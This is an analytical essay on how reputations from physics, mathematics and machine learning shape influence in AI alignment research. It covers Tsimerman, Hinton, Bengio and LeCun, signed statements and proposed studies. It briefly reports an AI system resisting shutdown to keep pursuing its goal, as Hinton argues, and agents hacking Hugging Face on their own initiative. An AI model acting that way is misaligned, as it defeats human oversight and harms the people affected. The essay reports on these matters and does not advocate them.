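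The organizer had also found little correlation between very high intelligence and the quality of people's later work. A selective program would produce that result even if ability mattered a good deal. Suppose that ability and later success have a correlation of r among everyone who might join, and that ability varies only u times as much among the people selected. The correlation in the selected group is then about

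ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

If r is 0.5 and u is 0.3, the result is about 0.17, which would be hard to detect in a few dozen people.

Wentworth's evidence is no better, because he was describing people at ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, who had already chosen to work on such questions. Physicists who saw no way to approach the subject would presumably not have attended. Seeing how to approach a problem is also different from solving it, as Delbrück found when he looked for new laws of physics in living things. Wentworth assumed that most current research was misdirected, and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments.

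Both accounts depend on what counts as success. The organizer judged people partly by whether they had succeeded in the existing community, where knowing its writings and sharing its outlook would help. Wentworth thought that community rewarded the wrong work, and wanted new physicists to form a largely separate one. A separate community might protect an unpopular but correct approach, but it could also let physicists decide among themselves what good alignment research is, with fewer critics who think differently. Econophysicists stayed mostly among physicists, and economists largely ignored them.

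### Physics and mathematics in practice

Several small groups have since tried to show what these disciplines can contribute, mostly through *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded the research group Simplex. In 2024, they and their colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each state and could plot the three probabilities as a point in a triangle. As the symbols arrive, the points trace out a fractal. Theory from physics predicted that the model would need to represent these probabilities too, and the researchers found the fractal in its internal activity.

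Another group, Timaeus, uses *singular learning theory*, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry. In this theory, each way in which a network could solve its task has a cost of approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error and λ measures how complex the solution is. Learning favors the solution with the lowest cost. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, while a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. The simple solution costs less until n reaches about 43,000, after which the complicated one does. A network may therefore change abruptly in how it solves a problem, much as water changes abruptly into ice. If researchers could detect such changes, they might notice when a system acquired a dangerous way of reasoning.

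The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, has also recruited among theoretical physicists. Its researchers try to predict how a neural network will behave from its internal structure, rather than by running it on many examples. Physicists have some relevant experience, since they routinely estimate the behavior of materials with far too many particles to track individually.

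These groups give better evidence of transferred skill than any famous recruit does. Their founders and staff are mostly unknown to the public, so their names can't explain much of the attention their work receives, although "physics" may still impress some funders. Simplex also made a prediction that could have been false. But the models in such experiments are usually tiny compared with commercial systems, and understanding how a network represents its beliefs is still far from controlling what it does.

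Some cryptographers also hope to transfer their skills. The website of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, presents its founders' record of turning vague ideas into precise definitions, in cryptography and other fields, as one of the things that distinguish it from other safety organizations. Cryptography is a good precedent for that kind of work. For example, cryptographers define secure encryption by imagining an attacker who chooses two messages, sees one of them encrypted and guesses which it was. If the attacker guesses correctly with probability P, the advantage over random guessing is

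|P − 1/2|,

and the encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can make this more than negligible. It is not obvious that anyone can define a safe AI system as neatly. The attacker's goal in the encryption game is clear, while much of the difficulty in alignment is in specifying what people want. The founders' record is a reasonable argument for giving them a chance, but it can't show that the precedent will hold.

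### Jacob Tsimerman

Recruiters had hoped for a Fields medallist. In July 2026, minutes after winning the medal, Jacob Tsimerman told reporters that he would soon start work in OpenAI's "safety division," according to Tiku (2026) in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a Washington Post report. The report describes him as a University of Toronto professor on leave. He won the medal mainly for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, which connects number theory and geometry. Cohen (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reported that he wanted to use mathematicians' formal language and methods of verification to study AI.

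He was already interested in the subject a year before the medal, when he published a paper with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also trained as a mathematician. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tried to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. It divided the possibilities into five categories. In the first, nobody intends to kill. In the others, a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system does. A case that fits several categories goes into the first that applies, so the categories cover everything without overlapping.

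The paper illustrates the categories with stories. In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for crops, and most people starve. Critch and Tsimerman offered no solutions because any solution would raise political questions about who should have the power to prevent such disasters.

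The paper shows a mathematician's taste for exhaustive classification, but it contains no theorem and no method for making an AI system safer. A careful writer with no mathematical reputation could have produced something similar. After the medal, many reports about Tsimerman mentioned the paper. Like the papers Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied, it had not changed, so the new attention did not come from better work. But the attention can't all be due to the medal, because Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI on the same day, and that was news in itself.

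The medal explains the press coverage better than it explains why he got the job. He had known since January that he had won, but the winners were announced only that week, and he and OpenAI had presumably been discussing the post before then. If so, the company probably wanted a leading mathematician who worried about AI risk, with or without a medal. Tiku observes that companies that hire academics gain their intellectual ability and keep some of the authority of an outside expert, and OpenAI could have wanted both.

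Tsimerman himself explains his move in terms of skill. In *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), he describes looking for areas of mathematics that could use expertise from another area but had not yet adopted it. He and two colleagues had already used tools from his work on the André–Oort conjecture to prove a conjecture about Hodge theory, a different way of studying geometric spaces. He thinks mathematicians could similarly help to prove that complex systems of AI agents won't behave in unintended ways. But both of his earlier subjects belonged to mathematics, where other mathematicians could check the proofs. AI safety is much further from his earlier work, and Hill and colleagues found that moves to more distant fields usually go worse.

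Tsimerman also had a reason to leave mathematics, because he thinks AI will end the career he had there. He told Quanta Magazine that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he had stopped taking graduate students because he could not promise them a career. His move resembles the well-timed conversions that Bourdieu described, though his fears about AI seem sincere.

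Many mathematicians were unimpressed by Tsimerman's move. According to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*, some considered it a betrayal, thought he was naïve to expect to change OpenAI from within, or objected that he was frightening young people away from mathematics. A few thought he should not have been given the medal, which is supposed to encourage further work in the subject. Tsimerman replied that people should be able to talk about things that are true but frightening. The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager" (quoted in BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, 2026).

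The complaints are evidence against the idea that one eminent recruit will easily attract the next. Kaplan had expected senior physicists to lend credibility among their colleagues, but some of Tsimerman's colleagues thought less of him for moving. Their reaction may have been worse because he joined an AI company when AI threatened their work. The evidence also comes from only a few conversations at one conference, and a journalist would have been less likely to hear from mathematicians who were quietly persuaded.

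By September, Tsimerman had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area and become its scientific director, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The institute is not affiliated with a company or university, and it is unclear whether he kept his job at OpenAI. He plans to bring mathematicians together and teach them the existing theory before they add to it, a sensible precaution against the overconfidence Ballantyne warns about. The institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027.

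The institute will sometimes publish lecture notes and blog posts without waiting for peer review, because Tsimerman thinks there is little time. This is common in alignment, where much influential work first appeared online. Skipping peer review may also give famous names more influence. Names swayed even Smith and Inoua's reviewers, and they probably matter more to people choosing which blog posts to read. Tsimerman says that he and his colleagues don't care about credit and would be delighted if someone else solved the problem first. If they don't need credit, they could release some of their work anonymously and see whether it received the same attention.

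In late November, Tsimerman (2026) made the case to a general audience in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, an opinion piece for Time magazine. The magazine introduced him as a Fields medallist.

### Posts before results

The table compares what the three best-known newcomers gained with what they had already done.

| Newcomer | Earlier reputation | What he gained | Relevant work beforehand |
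|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Theoretical physics | Co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic | A major result in machine learning |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum computing and complexity theory | Two years at OpenAI and an audience on AI safety | No results in alignment |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Number theory and geometry | A post at OpenAI, an institute to direct and wide press coverage | A classification of extinction scenarios |

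Aaronson and Tsimerman both received posts before they had technical results in alignment. Employers and funders back many newcomers that early, so the timing alone does not show that the two had outsized influence, but they were offered more. Wentworth's imaginary Alice and Bob start with a place in a training program or a short grant and have a few months to show that they can do something useful, while Tsimerman can decide what a whole institute works on.

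The extra trust could still be reasonable. Proving the André–Oort conjecture is strong evidence of ability and persistence, and a funder who knows little about how a newcomer will do in alignment should give it some weight. But that evidence comes from mathematics, and Aaronson's two years at OpenAI and Tsimerman's first months in the field don't yet show how well it predicts success in alignment. Giving someone power over a research agenda is also harder to reverse than giving them a short grant. If Tsimerman is wrong about which problems matter, the mathematicians he recruits may spend years on the wrong ones.

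A fairer comparison would be with mathematicians of similar ability who narrowly missed the medal, as in Borjas and Doran's study. If several of them entered alignment at about the same time, a researcher could compare their posts, money and press coverage with the medallists', then have specialists judge everyone's work without seeing the names. If the medallists received much more for work of the same quality, the medal would probably be the reason. So far, too few medallists or near-medallists have moved into alignment for such a study.

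## How much authority do machine learning's leading figures have over alignment?

Unlike most physicists and mathematicians who enter alignment, the leading figures in machine learning have built AI systems. They helped invent the methods behind today's systems, so part of their authority in alignment comes from relevant expertise. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has studied how neural networks learn for about fifty years.

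Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a broader question. Let C mean that developers build systems more capable than people, G that these systems pursue harmful goals, and F that people fail to stop them. The probability of this kind of catastrophe is then

P(C) × P(G given C) × P(F given C and G).

Two researchers might agree that the first factor is 0.8, but if one puts the second and third at 0.5 each and the other puts them at 0.1 each, their final estimates will be 20% and 0.8%. Experience of building neural networks helps most with estimating the first factor and somewhat with the second. The third depends on companies, governments and armies, which computer scientists have not usually studied.

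Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that she has seen a lot of harm come from treating technical experts as authorities on social effects they have not studied. She wants policymakers to consult experts on the social side of AI at least as much as technical ones. This is sensible advice about AI's effects on jobs or policing. But nobody has studied a society with machines more capable than people, so social scientists would be extrapolating too.

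Pioneers of machine learning have made poor forecasts about it. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now reads many scans very well, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that language models, however large, would never learn some facts from text, such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models could answer questions about such situations. Hinton's mistake was partly about hospitals, while LeCun's was about the technology itself. One mistake each is too little evidence to judge how well they forecast in general, but it is a reason to examine their arguments as well as their credentials.

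### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

Hinton told Kennedy (2026) that there is "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He worries about what a highly capable system would do if people were an obstacle to its goal. He argues in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) that even without a malicious user, a system could adopt subgoals that give it a reason to get rid of people. For example, almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it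 can't achieve the goal afterwards. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made this argument years before Hinton took it up.

Bengio, the most cited living scientist, gives a similar warning in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. LeCun blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. Better sandboxes would have helped, but his explanation does not remove the problem that alignment researchers study, since people often ask for one thing and intend another.

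In Seoul that October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI would advance gradually in different areas, so no system could suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He also said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These are large exceptions, because AI companies build their systems by writing software. Hinton, by contrast, thinks AI systems are close to being able to develop their own successors without human help. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly systems will improve and whether engineers will have time to correct mistakes, and winning an award for deep learning doesn't settle either question.

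### What changed in 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to match human intelligence, until the latest chatbots changed his mind. Bengio had already signed an open letter that March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter asked companies to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months.

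Machine learning's leading figures mostly repeated arguments about alignment that others had made for years, so any increase in attention is more likely to reflect who was speaking than what they said. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". It is now a popular subject in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

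However, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Millions of people could see that AI was improving quickly, and seeing this had also changed Hinton's mind. Interest in alignment would probably have grown a good deal without him or Bengio, and nobody can say how much they added.

Bengio's gains are easier to trace. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the British government announced that he would chair an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. He was known for deep learning rather than for alignment results, although building up Mila, a large research institute in Montreal, had given him relevant experience for coordinating many scientists. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It started with about $30 million from donors,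 which an unknown researcher with the same plan would have struggled to raise.

The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, with Bengio as first author. He could not simply publish his own opinions in it, because about 30 countries had nominated members of its advisory panel. The report's contributors also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their skepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe. The report stated that experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI.

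A chair can still influence which subjects receive attention. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) complain that the report Bengio chaired focused on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. That overstates the case, since the report has a section on bias. It would be fairer to criticize the report's emphasis, and that criticism would apply to the governments that asked for a report on safety as well as to Bengio.

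Hinton has influence mainly as a speaker. Ma reports that he addressed a briefing for US senators in September 2026. That November, he gave the platform to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, at a Toronto lecture series that bears Hinton's name. Field (2026) called both men AI pioneers in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia. Christiano has worked on alignment for much longer than Hinton, but many people in the audience probably came because of Hinton's name. An eminent researcher can use their reputation to get specialists a hearing without being an authority on the specialists' subject.

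### Equal prizes, opposite claims

If a Turing Award made someone a reliable judge of AI risk, three winners should be a better guide than one. Suppose that each is right with probability q, independently of the others, and that a listener starts out undecided. If two of them say that the risk is serious and one says it is not, the odds that the majority is right are

q²(1 − q) / [q(1 − q)²] = q/(1 − q).

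If each of the three winners independently has a probability q of being right, a two-to-one split is only as informative as one winner's opinion, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. If q is 0.7, the listener should be 70% confident in the majority. But the three are not independent, since LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. Their shared training makes any agreement between them weaker evidence. It also makes it unlikely that they disagree because one of them doesn't understand neural networks.

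The disagreement also lets audiences choose which authority to cite. A politician who wants to regulate AI can quote Hinton, and one who doesn't can quote LeCun. Each may seem to be deferring to an expert while choosing the one who agrees with them. The scientist's prestige might then make a policy easier to defend without having affected the decision.

The comparison is not a useful natural experiment because the three now differ in standing as well as in their opinions. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Bengio has more citations, and LeCun was the chief AI scientist at Meta. If governments listen to Hinton more than to LeCun, the reason could be the Nobel Prize, the quality of his arguments, or that a warning of extinction is harder to ignore.

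Their interests differ too, though all three may be sincere. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build AI that learns how the physical world works, and that he considers large language models a dead end. In June he was raising $1 billion for his company, AMI Labs, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). His alternative looks more attractive to investors if he can persuade them that language models are neither very capable nor very dangerous. Bengio's nonprofit depends on donors who worry about AI risk. Hinton has the least obvious financial interest, though his warnings bring him attention.

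Other pioneers also disagree. Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). Surveys give a better picture of opinion in the field than a few famous individuals do. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. The typical respondent was less worried than Hinton and more worried than LeCun. However, most invited researchers did not respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

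### Signing a statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It listed Hinton and Bengio first among the signatories, followed by the heads of leading AI companies. LeCun did not sign. Because the statement included no argument or evidence, it could persuade readers only through the names attached to it, which made it an unusually direct attempt to use the signatories' scientific and commercial standing to raise public concern.

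This could be a reasonable way to persuade people. Someone who thought that only eccentrics worried about extinction would have learned otherwise from the list. The heads of AI companies also seemed to be speaking against their own interests, which usually makes testimony more credible, though some critics thought the warning advertised how powerful their products were.

Signing the statement did not commit anyone to anything. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* listed the signatures of four Anthropic co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and chief executive Dario Amodei, in its entry on how openly the company discusses extreme risks. A year later, according to Constantin's summary, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of, among other things, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

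The November 2026 statement relies on a different kind of authority than in 2023, when the most prominent names were people who had built AI. On the day the statement appeared, its website displayed about 90 names, including about a dozen mathematicians and seven academic philosophers, but not Hinton, Bengio or LeCun. In an interview that week, Hinton told Kennedy he was glad that Anthropic at least warned about the dangers, though its argument for racing ahead did not convince him.

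The signatories' expertise varies widely. Judea Pearl won the Turing Award for work on how machines can reason about probability and causes. Steven Pinker is a psychologist who has long been skeptical of predictions that AI will destroy humanity. Max Tegmark is a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned on AI risk for more than a decade. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

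Their disagreement makes the list more informative, because people who normally oppose one another are less likely to be repeating one group's opinion when they all distrust a company. But few of them have special knowledge of how Anthropic operates, and the list doesn't show how many people declined to sign. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition, while Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the Center's newsletter that it had led the statement. The word "joined" draws attention to the eminent signatories and away from the organization that recruited them.

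### Did the signatures change anything?

Eight days after the 2023 statement, the British government announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the statement had an effect. The week before it appeared, however, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed extreme risks in a meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were among the statement's most prominent signatories. Their private access to him probably mattered at least as much as their signatures.

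The letter that Bengio signed in March 2023 is easier to judge because it asked for something specific, a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It received more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused.

The 2026 statement did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. The company went public the next day and raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. It might have raised more without the statement, but one day was too little time for most investors to reconsider. The statement could have had more effect on legislators or on people deciding whether to work for Anthropic, but no published study has measured either effect.

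Signed letters seem to work better when the signers can withhold something the recipient needs. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, and attributed their successes to a shared culture and to employers' need for scarce talent. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Most of those employees were not famous, but Google needed them and they could threaten to resign, which a prominent researcher outside the company cannot do.

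Even these successes may not last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies which once broadly prohibited military uses of their systems now work with armed forces.

### Who has influence inside alignment?

A researcher can be famous outside a field without having much authority within it. Roytburg and Miller examined papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find out who connects the people working on AI. They compared AI safety, which in their usage includes alignment and existential risk, with AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 of 102,329 papers, then mapped which authors had written papers together.

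They measured influence by *shortest paths*. If Ann has written one paper with a safety researcher and another with an ethics researcher, the shortest path between those two runs through Ann. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 of the 4,564 in the network, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

The figure is less striking beside the study's own comparisons. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths. When they rewired the network at random but kept each author's number of links, the top 1% carried 38.3%. So most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which is common in science, and little of it is specific to the divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile because the top 1%'s share falls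 to zero after they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happens in both kinds of randomized network.

There is better evidence that the safety and ethics communities are separate. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

The study measures concentration and does not show whether prestige carried over from other fields. The 46 people could include both a famous physicist and someone who has worked on AI safety since graduate school. Finding out whether outside reputations matter would require checking what the best-connected authors had done before. The study also left out preprints and online posts, so the network could be missing someone whose essays changed the field.

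In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety recruit newcomers through online forums and career advice, make forecasts, write research papers and run prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many of its members are inspired by effective altruism or by concern for the distant future. The paper opens with the example of a student who joins a reading group, finds the online forums, takes a job at an AI company and then realizes that the same community is influencing journalists and officials. On this account, the community's influence comes more from having members in many institutions than from a few eminent recruits.

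Transformer, a news site about AI, describes how the community decides whom to trust. To join the Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, authors need "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small research team, said it was much easier to consider people he already knew than strangers he would have to vet. Money is concentrated too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

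In Bourdieu's terms, alignment has its own scientific capital, which newcomers earn by impressing people in the community. This capital counts for little in universities. Krueger has written that some established academics consider the people on LessWrong overconfident about subjects they don't understand. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. An eminent machine learning researcher may therefore have much more authority with governments than with alignment researchers, who have their own standards and leading figures.

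Bourdieu associated that kind of independence with reliable science, but only where rivals check one another's work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. This is less serious than it sounds, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself and the sample was tiny. Nine of the ten also discussed their limitations. Still, a lack of independent checks lets reputation count for more, whether the author earned it inside or outside the field.

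People in the field recognize some of these problems. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and 2024. Among the mistakes they most often saw in their own community were excessive insularity and too little independent thought, although there was no consensus. Several also criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, none of whose staff took part. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has since responded to such criticism by including more work on governance and on the safety of whole systems.

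### Influence without credentials

Researchers can become influential in alignment without a reputation from another field, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did. He did not attend high school or university. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and published mostly online. Many leading alignment researchers say that his essays and his *Harry Potter* fan fiction helped persuade them to enter the field. He had few competitors at first, so he could help define the problems and gather the readers who would later work on them.

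Yudkowsky became a leading figure in a new field without credentials, but people in older fields were more willing to listen to professors. Transformer credits a handful of established academics with bringing alignment to mainstream machine learning researchers, including Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Yudkowsky might have had more influence with a doctorate, so his success doesn't show that credentials are worthless.

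Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has no university degree either. He became known for clear, illustrated explanations of neural networks and for showing that parts of a network respond to recognizable features, such as curves or dogs' heads. His work at Google and OpenAI, and later his position as a co-founder of Anthropic, gave him some of the standing that other researchers get from a university. Hendrycks thinks Anthropic's leaders and the funders associated with them have drawn too many people into Olah's kind of research. If Hendrycks is right, Olah's agenda may have outsized influence, but not because of a reputation from another field.

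Employment at a leading company can also substitute for scientific eminence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that employees of these companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post reached a huge audience, although few people outside the industry had heard of him. Jordan told Cerf that young people who resign like this know they will attract attention, and complained that many of them aren't really engineers. But Coxon's claim was partly about what his colleagues believed, and a former colleague is better placed to know that than a Turing Award winner who has never worked there.

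### How to test for outsized influence

These examples show that alignment researchers can gain influence with or without a prior reputation. A study would have to compare many newcomers to find out how much a reputation adds. It could avoid survivorship bias by starting with everyone who applied for an alignment grant or training program over several years.

The researchers would match newcomers of similar ability but different reputations, as in the comparison of Fields medallists with near-medallists. They might pair a well-known machine learning researcher with one whose papers are equally good but less celebrated. Several judges would then assess each newcomer's first piece of alignment research without seeing the author's name. The judges should come from different parts of the field, because alignment researchers disagree about what good work is, and any judge who guesses the author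 should be excluded. Judging the first piece matters because a famous newcomer may soon receive money and assistants that improve later ones.

Three years on, the study would measure each newcomer's funding, citations from people other than their collaborators, and effect on the field's agenda. For the last of these, it could count how many other researchers had taken up the newcomer's problem, compared with the number who were working on it before. If Y is one of these outcomes, W the judges' average score, S the newcomer's measured ability and R their earlier reputation, the study would estimate

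Y = a + bW + cS + dR + error.

The coefficient d is the outsized part. The judges' scores could also help distinguish skill from selection by showing whether physicists did better work than equally able newcomers from other fields.

Imperfect judging could make reputation seem more important than it is. Suppose that influence depends only on the true quality of the work, that quality has a correlation of ρ with reputation, and that a single judge's score contains as much random error as information. Leaving ability aside, and measuring quality, reputation and influence in standard deviations, a study with k judges would on average estimate

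d = ρ / (1 + k(1 − ρ²)),

although the correct answer is zero. If ρ is 0.5, one judge gives a false reputation effect of 0.29, while five judges reduce it to about 0.11. The study would therefore need many judges for each piece, or a statistical correction based on how often they disagree.

A study comparing well-known and little-known newcomers would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Training programs might supply enough people with a modest reputation, such as that from a doctorate at a famous department, but there are too few Turing Award winners for such a comparison. For someone like Hinton, researchers could instead track citations to older papers that made the arguments he later adopted, and compare them with citations to similar papers he never mentioned.

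A large funder could run part of the test much sooner by hiding the names on grant applications from a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two halves' decisions on the same proposals.

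## Is prestige now flowing the other way?

Physicists and mathematicians who took an interest in alignment before 2023 brought their reputations to a subject that most academics ignored. AI research has since won two Nobel Prizes and drawn many professors out of universities, so some prestige may now be flowing the other way. Alignment may now attract ambitious people. AI researchers may have gained authority in physics, biology and mathematics. Or AI companies may have overtaken universities as the most respected places to do research. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a biologist might admire what AI has done for the study of proteins and still consider alignment a fringe subject.

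### Demand for places in alignment

Young researchers want to work on alignment. The mentoring program MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, an online comment from someone at the program. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in 2022 but 27% for winter 2026. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026) and has 120 places, according to its *Summer 2026* page. That would be an acceptance rate of about 5.5%, so the rate seems to have stopped falling as the program grew.

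Jobs that involve no research are just as hard to get. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, estimates that it hires about 2% of applicants for operations jobs. At SPAR, another program that matches newcomers with mentors, the most popular project in fall 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR tells applicants that well-known mentors and prestigious organizations usually attract more applications. People who want to enter alignment therefore seem to care about prestige within the field, whether or not they care about prestige outside it.

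But a low acceptance rate is poor evidence of prestige. Walmart reportedly received more than 23,000 applications for about 600 jobs at its new stores in Washington, DC, in 2013, which also comes to less than 3%. The rate depends on how many places there are, how well they pay and how easy it is to apply. AI has presumably made applications quicker to write.

Some alignment fellowships pay very well. Rumage (2026) reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that Anthropic's pays that amount, or about $200,000 a year, and requires neither publications nor experience in machine learning. More than 40% of its first fellows then joined Anthropic full-time. Someone who only wanted a job at a leading AI company would have good reason to apply. MATS, a nonprofit, pays less, at $6,400 a month, but also provides housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of computing power. The jobs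 applicants turn down would be better evidence than the applications themselves. If people with equally well-paid offers from ordinary software companies usually chose alignment, then interest in the subject or its prestige would have to explain the choice.

What established scientists think of alignment is less clear. Computer science departments have become more welcoming, but the mixed reaction to Jacob Tsimerman's move suggests that some mathematicians have not. There seems to be no published survey of how physicists or biologists rate the field. Until there is one, it is safer to say that alignment is in demand than that it has high status.

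The comment about MATS also describes rising scores on measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings and a standard programming test. As competition makes programs more selective, selection will explain more of their graduates' later success, and admission will itself become a mark of prestige.

### Does using AI advance a scientist's career?

Scientists in other fields who use AI tend to publish more, be cited more and lead projects sooner. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for those that used AI methods, and found 310,957, or 0.75%. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average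 of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the others.

Part of the citation gap exists because scientists who use AI write more papers, but a single AI paper also received about twice as many citations a year as other papers. The advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that the most able scientists simply adopted AI first. But early publication records can't capture everything that matters, such as access to money or to a helpful computer scientist.

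If AI does cause the advantage, it could be because the methods help scientists discover more, or because AI's reputation leads reviewers and readers to favor work that sounds modern. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared over a million papers on measures that combine novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Scientists who applied existing AI tools tended to combine known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem introduced more new terms and had the most impact.

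These differences suggest that AI is more than a fashionable label, because a label should have much the same effect however the scientist used the method. However, citations are part of the measure, so fashion could still inflate the results. Researchers could test for this with an experiment like Eriksson's with nonsense mathematics. They could add an irrelevant neural network to some abstracts and an equally irrelevant conventional method to others, then see which readers preferred.

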